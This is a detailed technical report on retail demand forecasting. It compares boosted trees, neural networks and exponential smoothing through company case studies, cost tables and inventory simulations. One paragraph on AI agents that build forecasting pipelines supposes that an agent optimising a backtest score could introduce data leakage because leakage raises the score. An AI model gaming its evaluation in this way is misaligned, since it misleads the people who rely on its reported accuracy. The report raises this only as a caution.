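| Linear regression on groups | 0.214 | 0.225 | 0.212 | 0.174 | 15 minutes |
| DeepAR | 0.195 | 0.345 | 0.267 | 0.172 | 74 minutes |
| Each product's own past quantiles | 0.229 | 0.238 | 0.219 | 0.180 | none |

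Grouping cut training time by a factor of about 800 and raised error by 3 to 10%. For intermittent products, LightGBM on groups was no better than quantiles taken directly from each product's history. Linear regression matched or beat it in every column, and was also ahead on Favorita's grocery data, with 0.275 against 0.290.

None of these models had prices, promotions or calendar columns. Long and colleagues conclude that linear models are a simple alternative to boosted trees when there are no such inputs. This fits the competition results, in which trees did best when covariates helped to predict sales. The grouping method also did well in M5, where every version with a Poisson distribution would have ranked among the top 50 entries for single products in single stores. Long and colleagues call their system feasible for production, which does not mean that Tokopedia runs it.

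### Walmart and Lidl

Walmart used boosted trees before the M5 competition drew wide attention to them. BigDATAwire (2019) describes an ensemble of an XGBoost-based model and a state-space model, a relative of exponential smoothing. The trees used about 350 features and produced forecasts for every product category. An earlier version on a cluster of ordinary computers had failed to finish its runs, so the team rewrote the code for graphics processors in two weeks. The new version finished its runs and was about as accurate.

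NVIDIA says Walmart forecasts 500 million item-store pairs a week and improved its accuracy by 4% with algorithms that train 20 times faster. NVIDIA makes the processors Walmart used, so it has an interest in the result, and it does not give the baseline for the 4%. Faster hardware does not make the same model more accurate, so the gain may come from more frequent training or more features.

After the contest, Seaman and Bowman wrote that its ideas would push forecasting in new directions, but the summary of their article does not name any that Walmart adopted. Walmart recently described forecasting models that analyse millions of signals, including past sales, weather and local demand. This description fits trees and neural networks equally well.

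Lidl uses boosted trees in a simpler way at a similar scale. PyCon DE & PyData's *Mastering Demand Forecasting* (2025), the summary of a talk by Moreno Schlageter and Yovli Duvshani, describes Lidl's ordering software, which makes hundreds of millions of forecasts a day. For warehouses, Lidl trains a separate LightGBM model for each item in each warehouse, whereas M5's leading teams trained pooled models.

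Local models make more sense for a warehouse than for a shop because a warehouse sums demand from many stores, so its data has fewer zeros and less noise. They also train independently, so Lidl can spread the work over many machines. But an item may have had too few promotions for its own model to learn from.

Lidl deals with this by separating the uplift, the extra sales due to a promotion or holiday, from the rest of the series. For example, if similar items sell 50% more during a leaflet week, the forecaster can divide the item's sales in past leaflet weeks by 1.5, train the model on the result, and multiply the forecast by 1.5 for the next leaflet week. This method estimates the uplift from many items but the base forecast from one item's sales. Schlageter and Duvshani also weight the training rows and features according to business knowledge. The summary gives no error figures, so it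 shows that the design works at Lidl's scale but not how it compares with a pooled model.

### Companies that left boosted trees

Picnic, a Dutch online supermarket, used boosted trees in its early years. Picnic explains in *From Supplier to Doorstep* that the trees captured basic patterns well enough until shopping habits changed suddenly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the models could not extrapolate to the new behaviour. The company now uses neural networks, including the Temporal Fusion Transformer, for its core forecasts.

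Trees cannot forecast above the range of their training data, so a jump in orders to record levels is difficult for them to predict. But a neural network trained before 2020 had not seen a lockdown either, and retraining on recent weeks or predicting the ratio to last week's orders would have helped the trees as well. Picnic's account includes no test of the two models on the same weeks, so the pandemic better explains why the company looked for another model than why a neural network was the right choice.

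Vela (2026) writes in *The amazing journey of leaving behind your best feature* that Picnic has spent three years improving a system built around the same network, which predicts the number of deliveries at each of its dozens of hubs. For these few, large totals, trends matter more than they do for store orders, and pooling data across thousands of products matters less.

Picnic explains in another post that customers who cannot get a delivery on a full Monday may order for Tuesday instead, so its records understate Monday's demand and overstate Tuesday's. Changing the model does not solve this. Picnic's *Running demand forecasting machine learning models at scale* advises forecasters to start with a very simple method, which helps them understand the forecasting problem and gives them something to fall back on.

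*EventCast* (2026) describes a neural network that a major e-commerce platform has used since March 2025. A language model gives it information about upcoming events, such as sales campaigns. Warehouse managers receive four-day forecasts every morning to plan staffing. For the first country in the paper's main comparison, the network's mean absolute error four days ahead was 0.293, compared with 0.399 for ChronosX, the best of the six other models.

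EventCast's gain over the six other models is large, but none of them was a boosted-tree model. One, the neural network PatchTST, had an error of 3.144, more than ten times EventCast's. This gap suggests that PatchTST lacked suitable settings or inputs, so beating it is weak evidence of EventCast's accuracy. A comparison with a LightGBM model that had columns for the same events would have been more informative.

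### Surveys of use

Company accounts come mostly from large firms with research teams. Kaggle's surveys of data scientists and machine-learning practitioners, which had about 20,000 respondents each in 2019 and 2020, cover a broader group. Januschowski and colleagues report that in both years linear and logistic regression were the most popular methods, followed by random forests and then boosted trees. Every kind of neural network ranked lower.

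The surveys predate the current pretrained models and cover all kinds of machine learning, including fraud detection and medical research. Many respondents were probably Kaggle contestants, who used boosted trees especially often, while planners who work only in spreadsheets were unlikely to come across the surveys. The rankings therefore show that trees were common tools in 2020, but not how many companies used them to forecast demand, or how many used exponential smoothing or spreadsheets instead.

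### When companies move to neural networks

Amazon and Zalando, which moved from trees to neural networks, both forecast millions of products far ahead, 52 weeks in Amazon's published tests and 26 weeks at Zalando. A network can produce all those weeks at once. If Zalando used its sales-event design for the weekly forecasts, with one LightGBM model for each country and period ahead, it would need 364 models for 14 countries and 26 weeks. The number of forecasts does not explain the move, since Lidl makes hundreds of millions a day with LightGBM and Walmart's ensemble with XGBoost covered 500 million item-store pairs a week.

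Both companies also had many researchers to assign to forecasting. Amazon's networks took several years to beat its forest, and 16 people wrote the paper on Zalando's transformer. A chain with two analysts could not have kept going through failures like Amazon's in the summers of 2014 and 2015. If Amazon had given up then, it would probably have published nothing about neural networks, and the public record would look more favourable to trees. The record may be just as misleading in favour of networks, because a company that tried one and returned to LightGBM has little reason to announce it.

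Companies' reasons for publishing also affect how credible their reports are. Picnic's posts appear on its recruitment site, where a transformer promotes the company better than a ten-year-old program would. Amazon and NVIDIA sell products related to their claims. Zalando's researchers had less to gain from reporting that LightGBM beat their own transformer on daily data, so that result is more credible than most.

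Outsiders cannot check any of these results because the sales data are private, but a retailer can still learn from the conditions in which companies chose their models. Short horizons, daily updates, many promotion columns and a small team favour boosted trees, as in Zalando's sales events. A neural network is worth trying when a retailer has long horizons, millions of related products and a permanent research group.

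Pretrained models may weaken the last condition, since a company that uses one does not have to design and train its own network. Amazon, the only company in the table that reports running such a model, built its own with decades of its sales data and a large research team. We can therefore infer little from its experience about how a grocer with 300 stores would fare with a model built elsewhere.

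## The cost of building, retraining and maintaining models

Whether boosted trees deserve their reputation as the cheap option depends on which costs a company counts. It pays for computing to tune and train the models and run the nightly forecasts, and for labour to build the features, monitor the results, repair faults and answer planners' questions.

### Computing costs for one million series

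Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, timed eight pooled models on M5. Every day for a year, each model forecast the next 28 days for 28,298 item-store series. Zanotti retrained the models at intervals ranging from one week to the whole year. The cloud machine had six processor cores, one graphics processor and 112 gigabytes of memory, and Zanotti priced it at $3.50 an hour.

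The published times combine training and prediction for the whole year, but comparing two retraining schedules separates them. A test year of 364 days with a 28-day horizon has 337 forecasting runs. Weekly retraining means training the model 49 times instead of once. XGBoost took 15,417 seconds on the weekly schedule and 1,160 seconds with one training, so each extra training took about 297 seconds. Subtracting one training from the 1,160 seconds leaves 863 for prediction, or about 2.6 seconds per run. The same arithmetic gives 4,427 seconds for retraining every 30 days, close to the 4,413 Zanotti measured.

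The table scales these times to one million series, assuming 30 nightly runs a month, the same price per hour and computing time proportional to the number of series.

| Model | One training, 28,298 series | One nightly run, 28,298 series | Monthly cost, 4 trainings | Monthly cost, 1 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 297 s | 2.6 s | $43 | $13 |
| LightGBM | 837 s | 10 s | $125 | $39 |
| CatBoost | 202 s | 1.5 s | $29 | $9 |
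| Linear regression | 217 s | 2.2 s | $32 | $10 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 145 s | 31 s | $52 | $37 |
| N-BEATS with covariates | 208 s | 33 s | $62 | $41 |

Two of the three tree-based models took longer to train than the perceptron and N-BEATS, but all three predicted much faster. LightGBM took three times as long as XGBoost, so settings such as the number of trees probably matter as much as the type of model. Linear regression is simple to fit but took slightly longer to train than CatBoost, presumably because much of the time went into computing lag features and forecast ranges, which the tree-based models also need.

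Pretrained models shift the cost from training to prediction. At the 0.40 seconds per 1,000 predictions that Prior Labs reports for TabPFN-3.5 on large tables, forecasting a million series 28 days ahead would take 3.1 hours a night. At $3.50 an hour, that is about $330 a month, plus the licence.

Tuning can cost much more than running the model. One XGBoost training on a million series costs about $10, so trying 100 settings on each of four test periods costs about $4,100, about as much as eight years of nightly forecasts with weekly retraining. Most companies would tune on a sample of series, which costs proportionally less.

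For a chain of this size, all these bills are small compared with salaries. If an analyst costs $100 an hour, LightGBM's monthly bill in the table equals the cost of 75 minutes of their work. For a billion series, the number Zanotti assumes for Walmart, LightGBM would cost $125,000 a month, enough to pay several people to work on reducing the bill.

### How often to retrain

Zanotti's results on M5 give little support for the assumption that a fresh model is more accurate, which leads many companies to retrain whenever new sales arrive. The first three numeric columns show the scaled squared error, and the last three show the average pinball loss over 14 quantiles. Lower is better for both.

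| Model | Error, weekly | Error, every 30 days | Error, never retrained | Quantiles, weekly | Quantiles, every 30 days | Quantiles, never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.736 | 0.245 | 0.247 | 0.254 |
| LightGBM | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.247 | 0.248 | 0.252 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.804 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0.263 | 0.266 | 0.277 |
| N-BEATS with covariates | 0.798 | 0.807 | 0.797 | 0.262 | 0.269 | 0.276 |

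A model up to a year old predicted the mean as well as one retrained every week. This is plausible because the lag features bring in the latest sales every night even when the trees stay the same. Quantile losses, however, were up to 5% higher after a year without retraining. Zanotti built the quantiles by adding a margin based on past errors, which becomes outdated. A company could recompute the margin from last month's errors without retraining the trees.

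Retraining every 30 days instead of weekly cut computing time by about 70% for tree-based models but only by 25 to 38% for neural networks, because most of the networks' computing time goes into prediction.

The study left out series with less than two years of history, so it did not test the items that an old model probably forecasts worst. A model trained in March has no data on a yoghurt launched in June or a type of promotion introduced in September. M5 demand was also stable, and Zanotti warns that the result may not hold where demand shifts. Monthly retraining seems a sensible default for a grocer, with an extra run when errors rise or many new items arrive.

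### Ensembles and transfer learning

Combining models multiplies computing time. Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, averaged the forecasts of two to five models on the same M5 series. XGBoost alone scored 0.739 in 15,417 seconds. Averaging it with LightGBM took 59,846 seconds, about four times as long, and scored no better, at 0.741. Averaging four models gave the best quantile loss, 2% better than XGBoost's, but took six times as long.

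XGBoost and LightGBM learn from the same columns in much the same way, so their errors are probably too alike for averaging to help. The neural networks made different errors but were clearly less accurate. Iyer and Dabbeeru gained about 3% at the item levels by averaging LightGBM with a neural network that was about as accurate, which suggests that a second model is worth building and maintaining only if it is accurate and its errors differ from those of the first.

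On the weekly VN1 data, the average of two neural networks scored 1.478, and the better network alone scored 1.554. LightGBM did much worse at 3.540, which is odd because 14 of the top 20 contest entries used it. Zanotti had no proven settings to copy for VN1, so these figures are weak evidence of how trees and networks compare on that data.

The M5 winner's 220 LightGBM models are an extreme case. Wellens, Udenio and Boute calculate in *Transfer learning for hierarchical forecasting* that the same design would need 231,000 models for Walmart's 10,500 stores. One store model took 10 to 20 minutes on a server, so even a single model per store would take 1,750 to 3,500 hours if each store sold only the 3,049 products in M5.

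Their remedy is transfer learning, in which a model starts from what another model has already learned. They train a few general models from scratch, copy them to similar stores and continue training each copy on its store's own data. On the winner's recursive store models, this method reached similar accuracy with about 25% less training time.

Training fewer models is simpler and saves more. In the rerun by Ma and Fildes, separate models for each store brought no gain for single items, and the winner's full set of models was only about 4% better than a single model across all levels. Transfer learning is therefore mainly useful to companies that want that last gain.

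### Exponential smoothing as the frugal option

Petropoulos and colleagues argue that retailers should accept a complex method only if its accuracy justifies its cost. On 50,045 monthly series, choosing among all 19 usable variants of exponential smoothing gave a mean absolute scaled error of 1.046 and took 1.27 seconds per series. Choosing among only eight gave an error of 0.942 and took 0.37 seconds. The larger set did worse mainly because it allowed trends that grow by a fixed percentage, which made some forecasts grow far too large. LightGBM had an error of 0.921, which is 2.2% lower than with the eight variants, but it took 7.7 seconds per series, including tuning.

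They then compared the methods on M5 over 13 successive 28-day periods, using a six-core desktop computer. The LightGBM entry is a 110-model version of the winning design.

| Method | Scaled error | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, 110 models | 0.717 | 0.710 |
| Exponential smoothing, all usable variants | 0.713 | 0.603 |
| Exponential smoothing, reduced set | 0.714 | 0.416 |

The three methods are practically tied. In the contest, the winner beat exponential smoothing by 3% at this level, but that score covered one period and gave more weight to items with high sales value, whereas this comparison weights every series equally. Petropoulos and colleagues also list no prices among LightGBM's inputs. The result is still a serious challenge to using trees at chains with few promotions, because it covers a full year.

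The cost comparison is less convincing. At $0.05 per core-hour, one forecasting cycle for a million series costs $9.90 with LightGBM and $5.80 with the reduced set, but the LightGBM figure includes retraining in every cycle. If the company retrains monthly, LightGBM only has to predict on the other nights. Refitting the reduced set every night would cost about $170 a month, more than any tree model in the first table, even though Zanotti's machine costs much more per core.

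Less frequent refitting would lower that bill, but Zanotti (2025) found in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* that exponential smoothing steadily lost accuracy on M5 as the refitting interval grew. Faster software helps more, since nightly refitting would cost about $13 a month at the 30 milliseconds per series that Januschowski and colleagues report for weekly data.

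Exponential smoothing therefore has no clear advantage in computing. It does require far less building and repair, because its only input is the sales history.

### Features as dependencies

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google made the standard argument about maintenance, that the model is a small part of a live system and most of the upkeep lies in the code and data around it. Data dependencies are particularly awkward because ordinary programming tools do not detect them. If the marketing department starts recording app coupons as price cuts, no program crashes, but the discount column no longer means what it did when the trees were trained.

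Changing one feature also changes how the model uses the others. If a team removes an old "days since last promotion" feature, the retrained trees will rely more on lags and prices, and forecasts may change even for items that had no promotion. Every such change needs a new test on past periods.

Boosted trees are exposed to this problem because they depend on hand-made features, about 350 of them in Walmart's 2019 system. However, the risk depends more on the number of separate data sources than on the number of features. Thirty lags and averages, for example, can all come from one sales table, and a forecasting library can compute them. If each of ten sources delivers correct data on 99.9% of nights, at least one fails on about four nights a year. With 40 sources, at least one fails on about 14 nights a year.

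Tree-based models can also hide data failures. If the price feed breaks and the column arrives empty, XGBoost sends each row down the default branch and still produces plausible forecasts, whereas a linear regression would usually stop with an error. A company using trees should therefore check the share of missing values in every column before each run, then compare total forecasts with the previous night's and with those of a simple method.

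Neural networks remove some of this work. In Zanotti's tests they received past sales, labels, calendar columns and events, and computed their own lags and averages. They still need the same price and promotion feeds, so they reduce the amount of code but not the number of data sources. They also add maintenance work because they have more settings that affect accuracy.

Promotions require manual work with any model. Kolassa gives the example of an offer that combines a discount on three units of one product with two full-price units of another, an app coupon and a prize draw. Someone has to turn that into columns the model can use, and next month's offer will be different.

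A team can limit maintenance costs by keeping only the features that improve the forecast enough to justify their upkeep. It can remove each data source in turn, retrain the model, and drop the source if the error on several test periods hardly changes. A weather feed that lowers error by 0.1% may cost more in repairs than it saves in stock.

### Forecasts that jump between runs

Even a sound pipeline can produce forecasts that change too much from one night to the next. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) illustrates the cost with a seller of perishable goods who orders three periods ahead and can revise the order later, paying a surcharge for extra units and a penalty for cancelled ones.

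Suppose the chain orders 100 pots of yoghurt. The next night's forecast raises the order to 130, and the following night's returns it to 100. With a surcharge of 20 pence and a penalty of 30 pence per pot, the two revisions cost £15, although the delivery is the same as in the first plan. According to the study, such costs are hard to measure in real supply chains.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of stability. Vertical stability means that forecasts for the same day change little from run to run. Horizontal stability means that the forecasts within one run change little from day to day. A common measure of vertical instability is the symmetric mean absolute percentage change (sMAPC). Two successive daily runs with a horizon of $h$ days have $h-1$ days in common. If the forecast for day $t$ is $a_t$ in the older run and $b_t$ in the newer one, the measure is an average over those common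 days:

$$\mathrm{sMAPC}=\frac{200}{h-1}\sum_{t}\frac{|b_t-a_t|}{|a_t|+|b_t|}$$

If Monday's forecast for Thursday is 6 pots and Tuesday's is 7, Thursday's term is 200 × (7 − 6)/(7 + 6), or 15%. The measure exaggerates changes for slow sellers, since a move from 0.1 to 0.2 pots counts as 67% but rarely changes an order. For quantiles, Zanotti proposes a pinball loss that uses the previous run's quantile in place of actual sales.

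Zanotti found that pooled models generally gave more stable mean forecasts when they were retrained less often. CatBoost improved the most among the tree-based models. The stability of quantile forecasts hardly changed on the daily data. Since accuracy barely fell, retraining less often saves money on both computing and changed orders.

A forecast that never changes is perfectly stable but ignores new information, so stability is not a goal in itself. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which proposes a score that combines accuracy and stability, acknowledges that the score penalises every revision equally. Raising a forecast because a sudden cold spell increases demand is justified, but a jump caused by random choices in retraining is not. Distinguishing these two kinds of revision is still an open problem.

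Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting*, built a penalty for horizontal instability into XGBoost's training loss. For $N$ training rows and $N_s$ pairs of neighbouring days in the same series $i$, the loss is:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i,t}(y_{i,t}-\hat y_{i,t})^2+\frac{\lambda}{N_s}\sum_i\sum_{t>1}|\hat y_{i,t}-\hat y_{i,t-1}|$$

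One test on up to 4,000 M5 series compared plain XGBoost with a modified version that included a neural network to summarise recent sales. The modified version's forecasts changed 6.7 to 7.7% less from day to day, and its root mean squared error was at most 0.72% higher. On 4,000 series, the modified version took 516 seconds to run instead of 53, mostly because of the network.

Smoothing XGBoost's finished forecasts, a much simpler method, cut the movement by almost half at 4,000 series, raised the error by 1.9% and took hardly any extra time. Neither result is clearly useful for store orders, because part of the movement reflects real changes in demand. Yoghurt sales, for example, rise on Saturdays, and a penalty on daily changes makes that rise harder to forecast.

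Forecast revisions between runs are the greater cost for a supplier, and Li and colleagues did not test them. Zanotti cites a method by Godahewa and colleagues that takes a weighted average of successive forecasts. With equal weights, an old forecast of 100 and a new one of 130 become 115. The method works with any model, and a company can choose the weights by testing how much accuracy is lost with each choice.

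### Explaining forecasts to planners

When a planner asks why the forecast for Saturday is 16 pots, exponential smoothing gives a short answer, such as a level of 10 and a Saturday factor of 1.6. A boosted model adds up hundreds of trees, so nobody can read off the reason. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, divide the forecast among the features:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

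Here $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the average forecast when only the features in $S$ are known. The value $\phi_j$ is the average change in $v$ from adding feature $j$, over every possible order of adding the features.

Suppose the average forecast is 6 pots. It rises to 10 if we know only that there is a promotion, to 8 if we know only that it is Saturday, and to 16 if we know both. Adding the promotion first raises the forecast by 4, and adding it second raises it by 8, so its value is the average of the two, 6. Saturday's value is the average of 2 and 6, which is 4. The average forecast and the two values add up to 16. For tree models, fast algorithms can compute such values without trying every subset of features.

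Kolassa doubts that this satisfies planners. Shapley values may help, but users without statistical training still find them hard to interpret and usually want a sum of effects. Shapley values already provide one, so the difficulty probably lies in the terms being added. Planners never use the column behind a statement like "The 28-day mean contributed 1.3 pots", and several overlapping lags may share the credit in ways that look arbitrary. With a Tweedie loss, the values are on a logarithmic scale, so a value of 0.4 means 49% more sales rather than a number of pots.

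Grouping the columns would help. The team can add up the contributions of all lags as "recent sales" and do the same for price, promotion and calendar, so that the planner sees four numbers. If promotion contributes nothing in a leaflet week, the forecaster can check whether the plan lists the wrong week.

Such a breakdown doesn't prove that the forecast is right. If the shelf was empty last week, the breakdown will show that low recent sales reduced the forecast, but not that customers wanted more. Petropoulos and colleagues report a view from a study of the American retailer Target that a company should accept slightly less accuracy in exchange for lower computing costs and models it can explain.

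### Agents that build forecasts

AI agents, which are language models that write and run code, could reduce this labour by building features, investigating broken feeds or drafting answers to planners. *Flowr* (2026) goes further with a design for supermarket chains in which a fine-tuned language model forecasts demand for every item in every store, and other agents use the forecasts to monitor stock and place orders.

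Using a language model to produce the forecasts looks expensive. Even at a hundredth of a cent per series, a million forecasts a night would cost $100, or $3,000 a month, compared with $13 to $125 for XGBoost or LightGBM. It would be cheaper to have the agent write and repair the pipeline while the tree-based models produce the forecasts.

There is little evidence on how well agents do this. *TemporalBench* (2026) tested agents on time-series tasks, including some on grocery sales. With one of DeepSeek's chat models, a single call succeeded on 0% and 2% of the tasks in two groups, while the best of four agent frameworks succeeded on 45% and 25%. Much stronger models are available at the end of 2026, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. They also measure answers to set tasks, whereas a retailer would want to know how many staff hours an agent saves on a live system.

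Cheaper labour would reduce the trees' main disadvantage, the work of maintaining features, but it would also make neural networks easier to build and tune, so it does not clearly favour either. Forecasting suits agents because every change can be scored automatically against past sales. However, an agent that works only to improve that score may introduce leakage, because leakage raises the score. A company should withhold the latest months of sales from the agent and use them to check its work.

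## What better accuracy is worth in stock and sales

A lower forecast error saves a retailer money only if it leads to fuller shelves or fewer unsold goods. The rules for turning forecasts into orders can shrink or even reverse the difference between two models.

### From forecast to order

An order has to cover the wait for its delivery (the lead time) and the days until the next delivery, which for the yoghurt is three days in total. If daily forecast errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 2.45 pots, the standard deviation of the three-day error is 2.45 × √3 = 4.2 pots. Szabłowski warns that errors over a lead time can be positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.3 between each pair of days, the standard deviation rises to 5.4 pots, so a safety buffer sized for 4.2 is a fifth too small.

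The size of the buffer depends on two costs. Let $c_s$ be the cost of being one unit short and $c_h$ the cost of having one unit left over. An extra pot saves $c_s$ if demand exceeds the current stock and costs $c_h$ if it does not. The chain should therefore add pots until stock reaches the smallest $Q$ for which

$$P(D\le Q)\ \ge\ \frac{c_s}{c_s+c_h}$$

Suppose a missed sale costs 50 pence and a leftover pot costs 10 pence. The best stock level is then the smallest that covers demand with a probability of at least 50/60, or 83%. If three-day demand follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 18, that level is 22 pots. The 22nd pot has a 20% chance of selling, so its expected gain is 10 pence and its expected loss is 8 pence. For a 23rd pot, the expected gain would be 7 pence and the expected loss 9 pence. A chain that stocks to the 95% level behaves as if a missed sale cost 19 times as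 much as a leftover pot.

The cost of an order also has a direct link to the pinball loss $\rho_\tau$, which trains quantile forecasts:

$$c_s\max(D-Q,0)+c_h\max(Q-D,0)=(c_s+c_h)\,\rho_\tau(D,Q),\qquad \tau=\frac{c_s}{c_s+c_h}$$

For a single delivery with no stock carried over, a model trained on the pinball loss at the right quantile level directly minimises the inventory cost. Averaging over many quantiles can hide differences at the quantile used to set stock. On M5, DeepAR with the negative binomial trailed the contest winner by 3% over all nine quantiles but by 11% at the 97.5% level. *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning* (Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow, 2019) applies a similar idea to forecasting models in general, choosing their parameters with an inventory cost function.

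If errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest expected cost is $(c_s+c_h)\,\varphi(z)\,\sigma$, where $z$ is the standard normal quantile at level $\tau$ and $\varphi$ is the normal density. This cost is proportional to $\sigma$, so a model with 3% less error reduces it by 3%. For the yoghurt, the expected cost is about 66 pence per delivery, so the better model saves about 2 pence. This calculation assumes that the store can order any quantity and orders at the right level, and that the sales record shows what customers wanted.

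### When cost follows error

Iyer and Dabbeeru simulated orders under similarly simple conditions. For every item, store and period, they ordered the 80th percentile of each model's demand forecast, estimated from that model's past errors. Each unit left over cost 1 and each unit short cost 4. The table shows the percentage difference from LightGBM alone for their neural network (the world model) and for the average of its forecasts and LightGBM's. A negative figure means a lower error or cost.

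| Data set | World model, item error | World model, order cost | Average, item error | Average, order cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkillers | +0.7 | +1.2 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| Bottled juice | −2.5 | −1.7 | −5.5 | −3.5 |
| Cheese | +4.9 | +7.7 | −2.7 | +0.6 |
| Frozen meals | +7.1 | +2.2 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Soft drinks | +6.1 | +7.0 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| Snack crackers | +5.6 | +4.0 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Breakfast at the Frat | +0.8 | +1.5 | −3.1 | −1.9 |
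| M5 | −3.0 | −2.8 | −3.4 | −2.3 |
| Favorita | −5.9 | −4.8 | −6.2 | −4.0 |

LightGBM and the world model rank in the same order on order cost as on error on all nine data sets, and the gaps are of similar size. The average of the two models' forecasts has the lowest item error on every data set but the outright lowest order cost on only four. Its error is 3.0% below LightGBM's on average, while its order cost is only 1.4% lower. One likely reason for the difference is that the error score weights items by revenue and squares the misses, whereas the order cost counts units.

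A second simulation measured how far a category plan would miss by adding up the absolute dollar errors for each category in each store. The average of the two models was best on seven data sets, and LightGBM was best on frozen meals and snack crackers. LightGBM also narrowly beat the world model on M5 and Favorita, where the world model had led to lower costs for store orders. The better single model can therefore depend on the decision, although the second simulation only measured forecast error.

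Neither simulation shows what a retailer would save. Iyer and Dabbeeru point out that the order simulation covers a single period, with no lead time, shelf life or stock carried over.

### When the order ignores the cost ratio

Marik, Saha and Chatterjee ranked seven forecasting methods by inventory cost in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which shares its short title with the paper on forecast stability. They used M5 data for one food department in California, forecast one day ahead and tested on 28 days. They also describe a simulation in which a distribution centre supplies the stores, but their tables give costs for only a single level of the supply chain. Each unit of excess stock costs 1, and each unit short costs 2, 5 or 10. The last column is calculated from their published errors and costs.

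| Model | Root mean squared error | Cost, shortage 2 | Cost, shortage 5 | Cost, shortage 10 | Order minus demand, units a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 2.207 | 1.858 | 3.704 | 6.781 | +0.01 |
| Temporal CNN (a convolutional network) | 2.260 | 1.888 | 3.674 | 6.652 | +0.10 |
| XGBoost | 2.294 | 1.926 | 3.839 | 7.028 | +0.01 |
| Gradient boosting, another program | 2.296 | 1.933 | 3.854 | 7.054 | +0.01 |
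| ARIMA | 2.636 | 2.179 | 4.258 | 7.722 | +0.10 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.677 | 2.157 | 4.182 | 7.558 | +0.14 |
| Yesterday's sales | 2.909 | 2.259 | 4.521 | 8.291 | 0.00 |

Ranking the models by cost gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The two networks swap places when shortages are expensive, and exponential smoothing moves ahead of ARIMA. XGBoost is third in both rankings, and its cost is 4.5% above the lowest when the shortage cost is 5.

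The swaps happened because the simulated store ordered exactly the point forecast, whatever the shortage cost. Its stock therefore met only 53 to 63% of demand, and a model that forecast too high gained by accident. Demand averaged about 1.6 units a day, and the convolutional network's orders were about 6% above that.

Ordering at the right level would have mattered more than the choice of model. For an item with Poisson demand, a mean of 1.6 and a shortage cost of 5, ordering the mean costs 3.1 a day. Ordering 3 units, the 83% quantile of demand, costs 2.1, which is a third less with the same forecast.

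The same effect can reverse the ranking of methods for spare parts, which customers may order only a few times a year. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, 2026) compared 38 methods on a logistics company's parts, using a record of 20,330 orders, a lead time of six months and the same safety factor for every method. The rank correlation between accuracy and the share of orders filled completely was −0.555, so the more accurate methods generally led to fewer complete orders. Stock based on forecasts from pretrained TimesFM filled 54% of orders and was 0.37 times that of a simple benchmark. With LightGBM, 77% of orders were filled with 1.16 times the benchmark's stock. With Croston's method, which forecasts the size of sales and the gap between them separately, 86% were filled with 1.42 times the benchmark's stock.

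Much of this "better service" comes from extra stock. When Chin and colleagues gave each method its own cost-minimising safety factor, the correlation shrank to −0.278 and was no longer statistically significant. On a sample of M5 items, with a simpler measure of service, the correlation was positive, at +0.359. The reversal is therefore mainly a warning about very sparse demand and a shared safety factor, and applies less to groceries.

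*Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller mismatch between accuracy and cost in a simulation of truck parts. XGBoost's mean absolute error was 17% below that of Croston's method, but its total cost was 11% higher. The researchers tuned every model to minimise absolute error, which favours low forecasts when most days have no sales. A retailer should therefore compare models only after setting the buffer separately for each.

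### Packs and whole units

The simulations above let a store order any quantity. Kolassa doubts that accuracy gains still help under the ordering rules of a real warehouse. If a store sells 3 units a week, a forecast of 4 is clearly better than one of 6. But if the product comes in packs of 8, both forecasts lead to an order for one pack when the shelf is empty and to no order when it holds 6 units.

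At a European retailer, only 168 of 929 SKUs (18%) could be ordered singly. The most common pack size was 12 units, used for 381 SKUs, and the largest was 100. Kolassa also examined 97.5% quantile forecasts for single products in M5 from six simple methods. Depending on the method, 73 to 90% of these forecasts were for 6 units or fewer. Two forecasts can therefore have significantly different pinball losses and still lead to almost the same stock.

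The argument is limited because the packs and the forecasts come from different retailers, and because daily quantiles are lower than those for the several days an order must cover. The forecast can also still affect when a pack is ordered. With 4 or 5 units in stock, the forecast of 6 triggers a pack and the forecast of 4 does not. If every stock level from 0 to 7 is equally likely, the two forecasts lead to different orders a quarter of the time.

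For slow sellers, ordering in whole units has much the same effect as ordering in packs. With Poisson demand and the 83% level, any forecast between 0.73 and 1.40 units for the whole period leads to a target stock of 2, so one model's forecast can be almost twice another's and still lead to the same order.

Kolassa makes an exception for promotions, where the quantities are much larger than a pack and a different forecast can change the order. With packs of 12, a forecast of 120 units means ordering 10 packs, and a forecast of 180 means ordering 15. Customers are especially annoyed when a promoted item is missing, and leftovers may take up shelf space long afterwards. For ordinary weeks, Kolassa suggests that companies ask whether changing pack sizes and delivery schedules would be a better use of their effort than reducing forecast error.

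### VN2: a contest scored on cost

VN2, the inventory contest that a CatBoost entry won, gave contestants 157 weeks of sales for 599 store-product pairs. They placed one order per pair each week for six weeks, and an order placed at the end of one week arrived at the start of the third week after. Unmet demand was lost at a cost of €1 per unit. Each unit left at the end of a week cost €0.20 and carried over to the next week without spoiling. Average sales ranged from 0.3 to 99 units a week, and 43% of weekly sales records were zero.

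Szabłowski trained CatBoost on all 599 series together, with a separate model for each of the next three weeks. The inputs were past sales, measures of trend and seasonality, the week of the year, and store and product labels. Szabłowski included the labels to improve the contest score and advises against relying on them in a live system.

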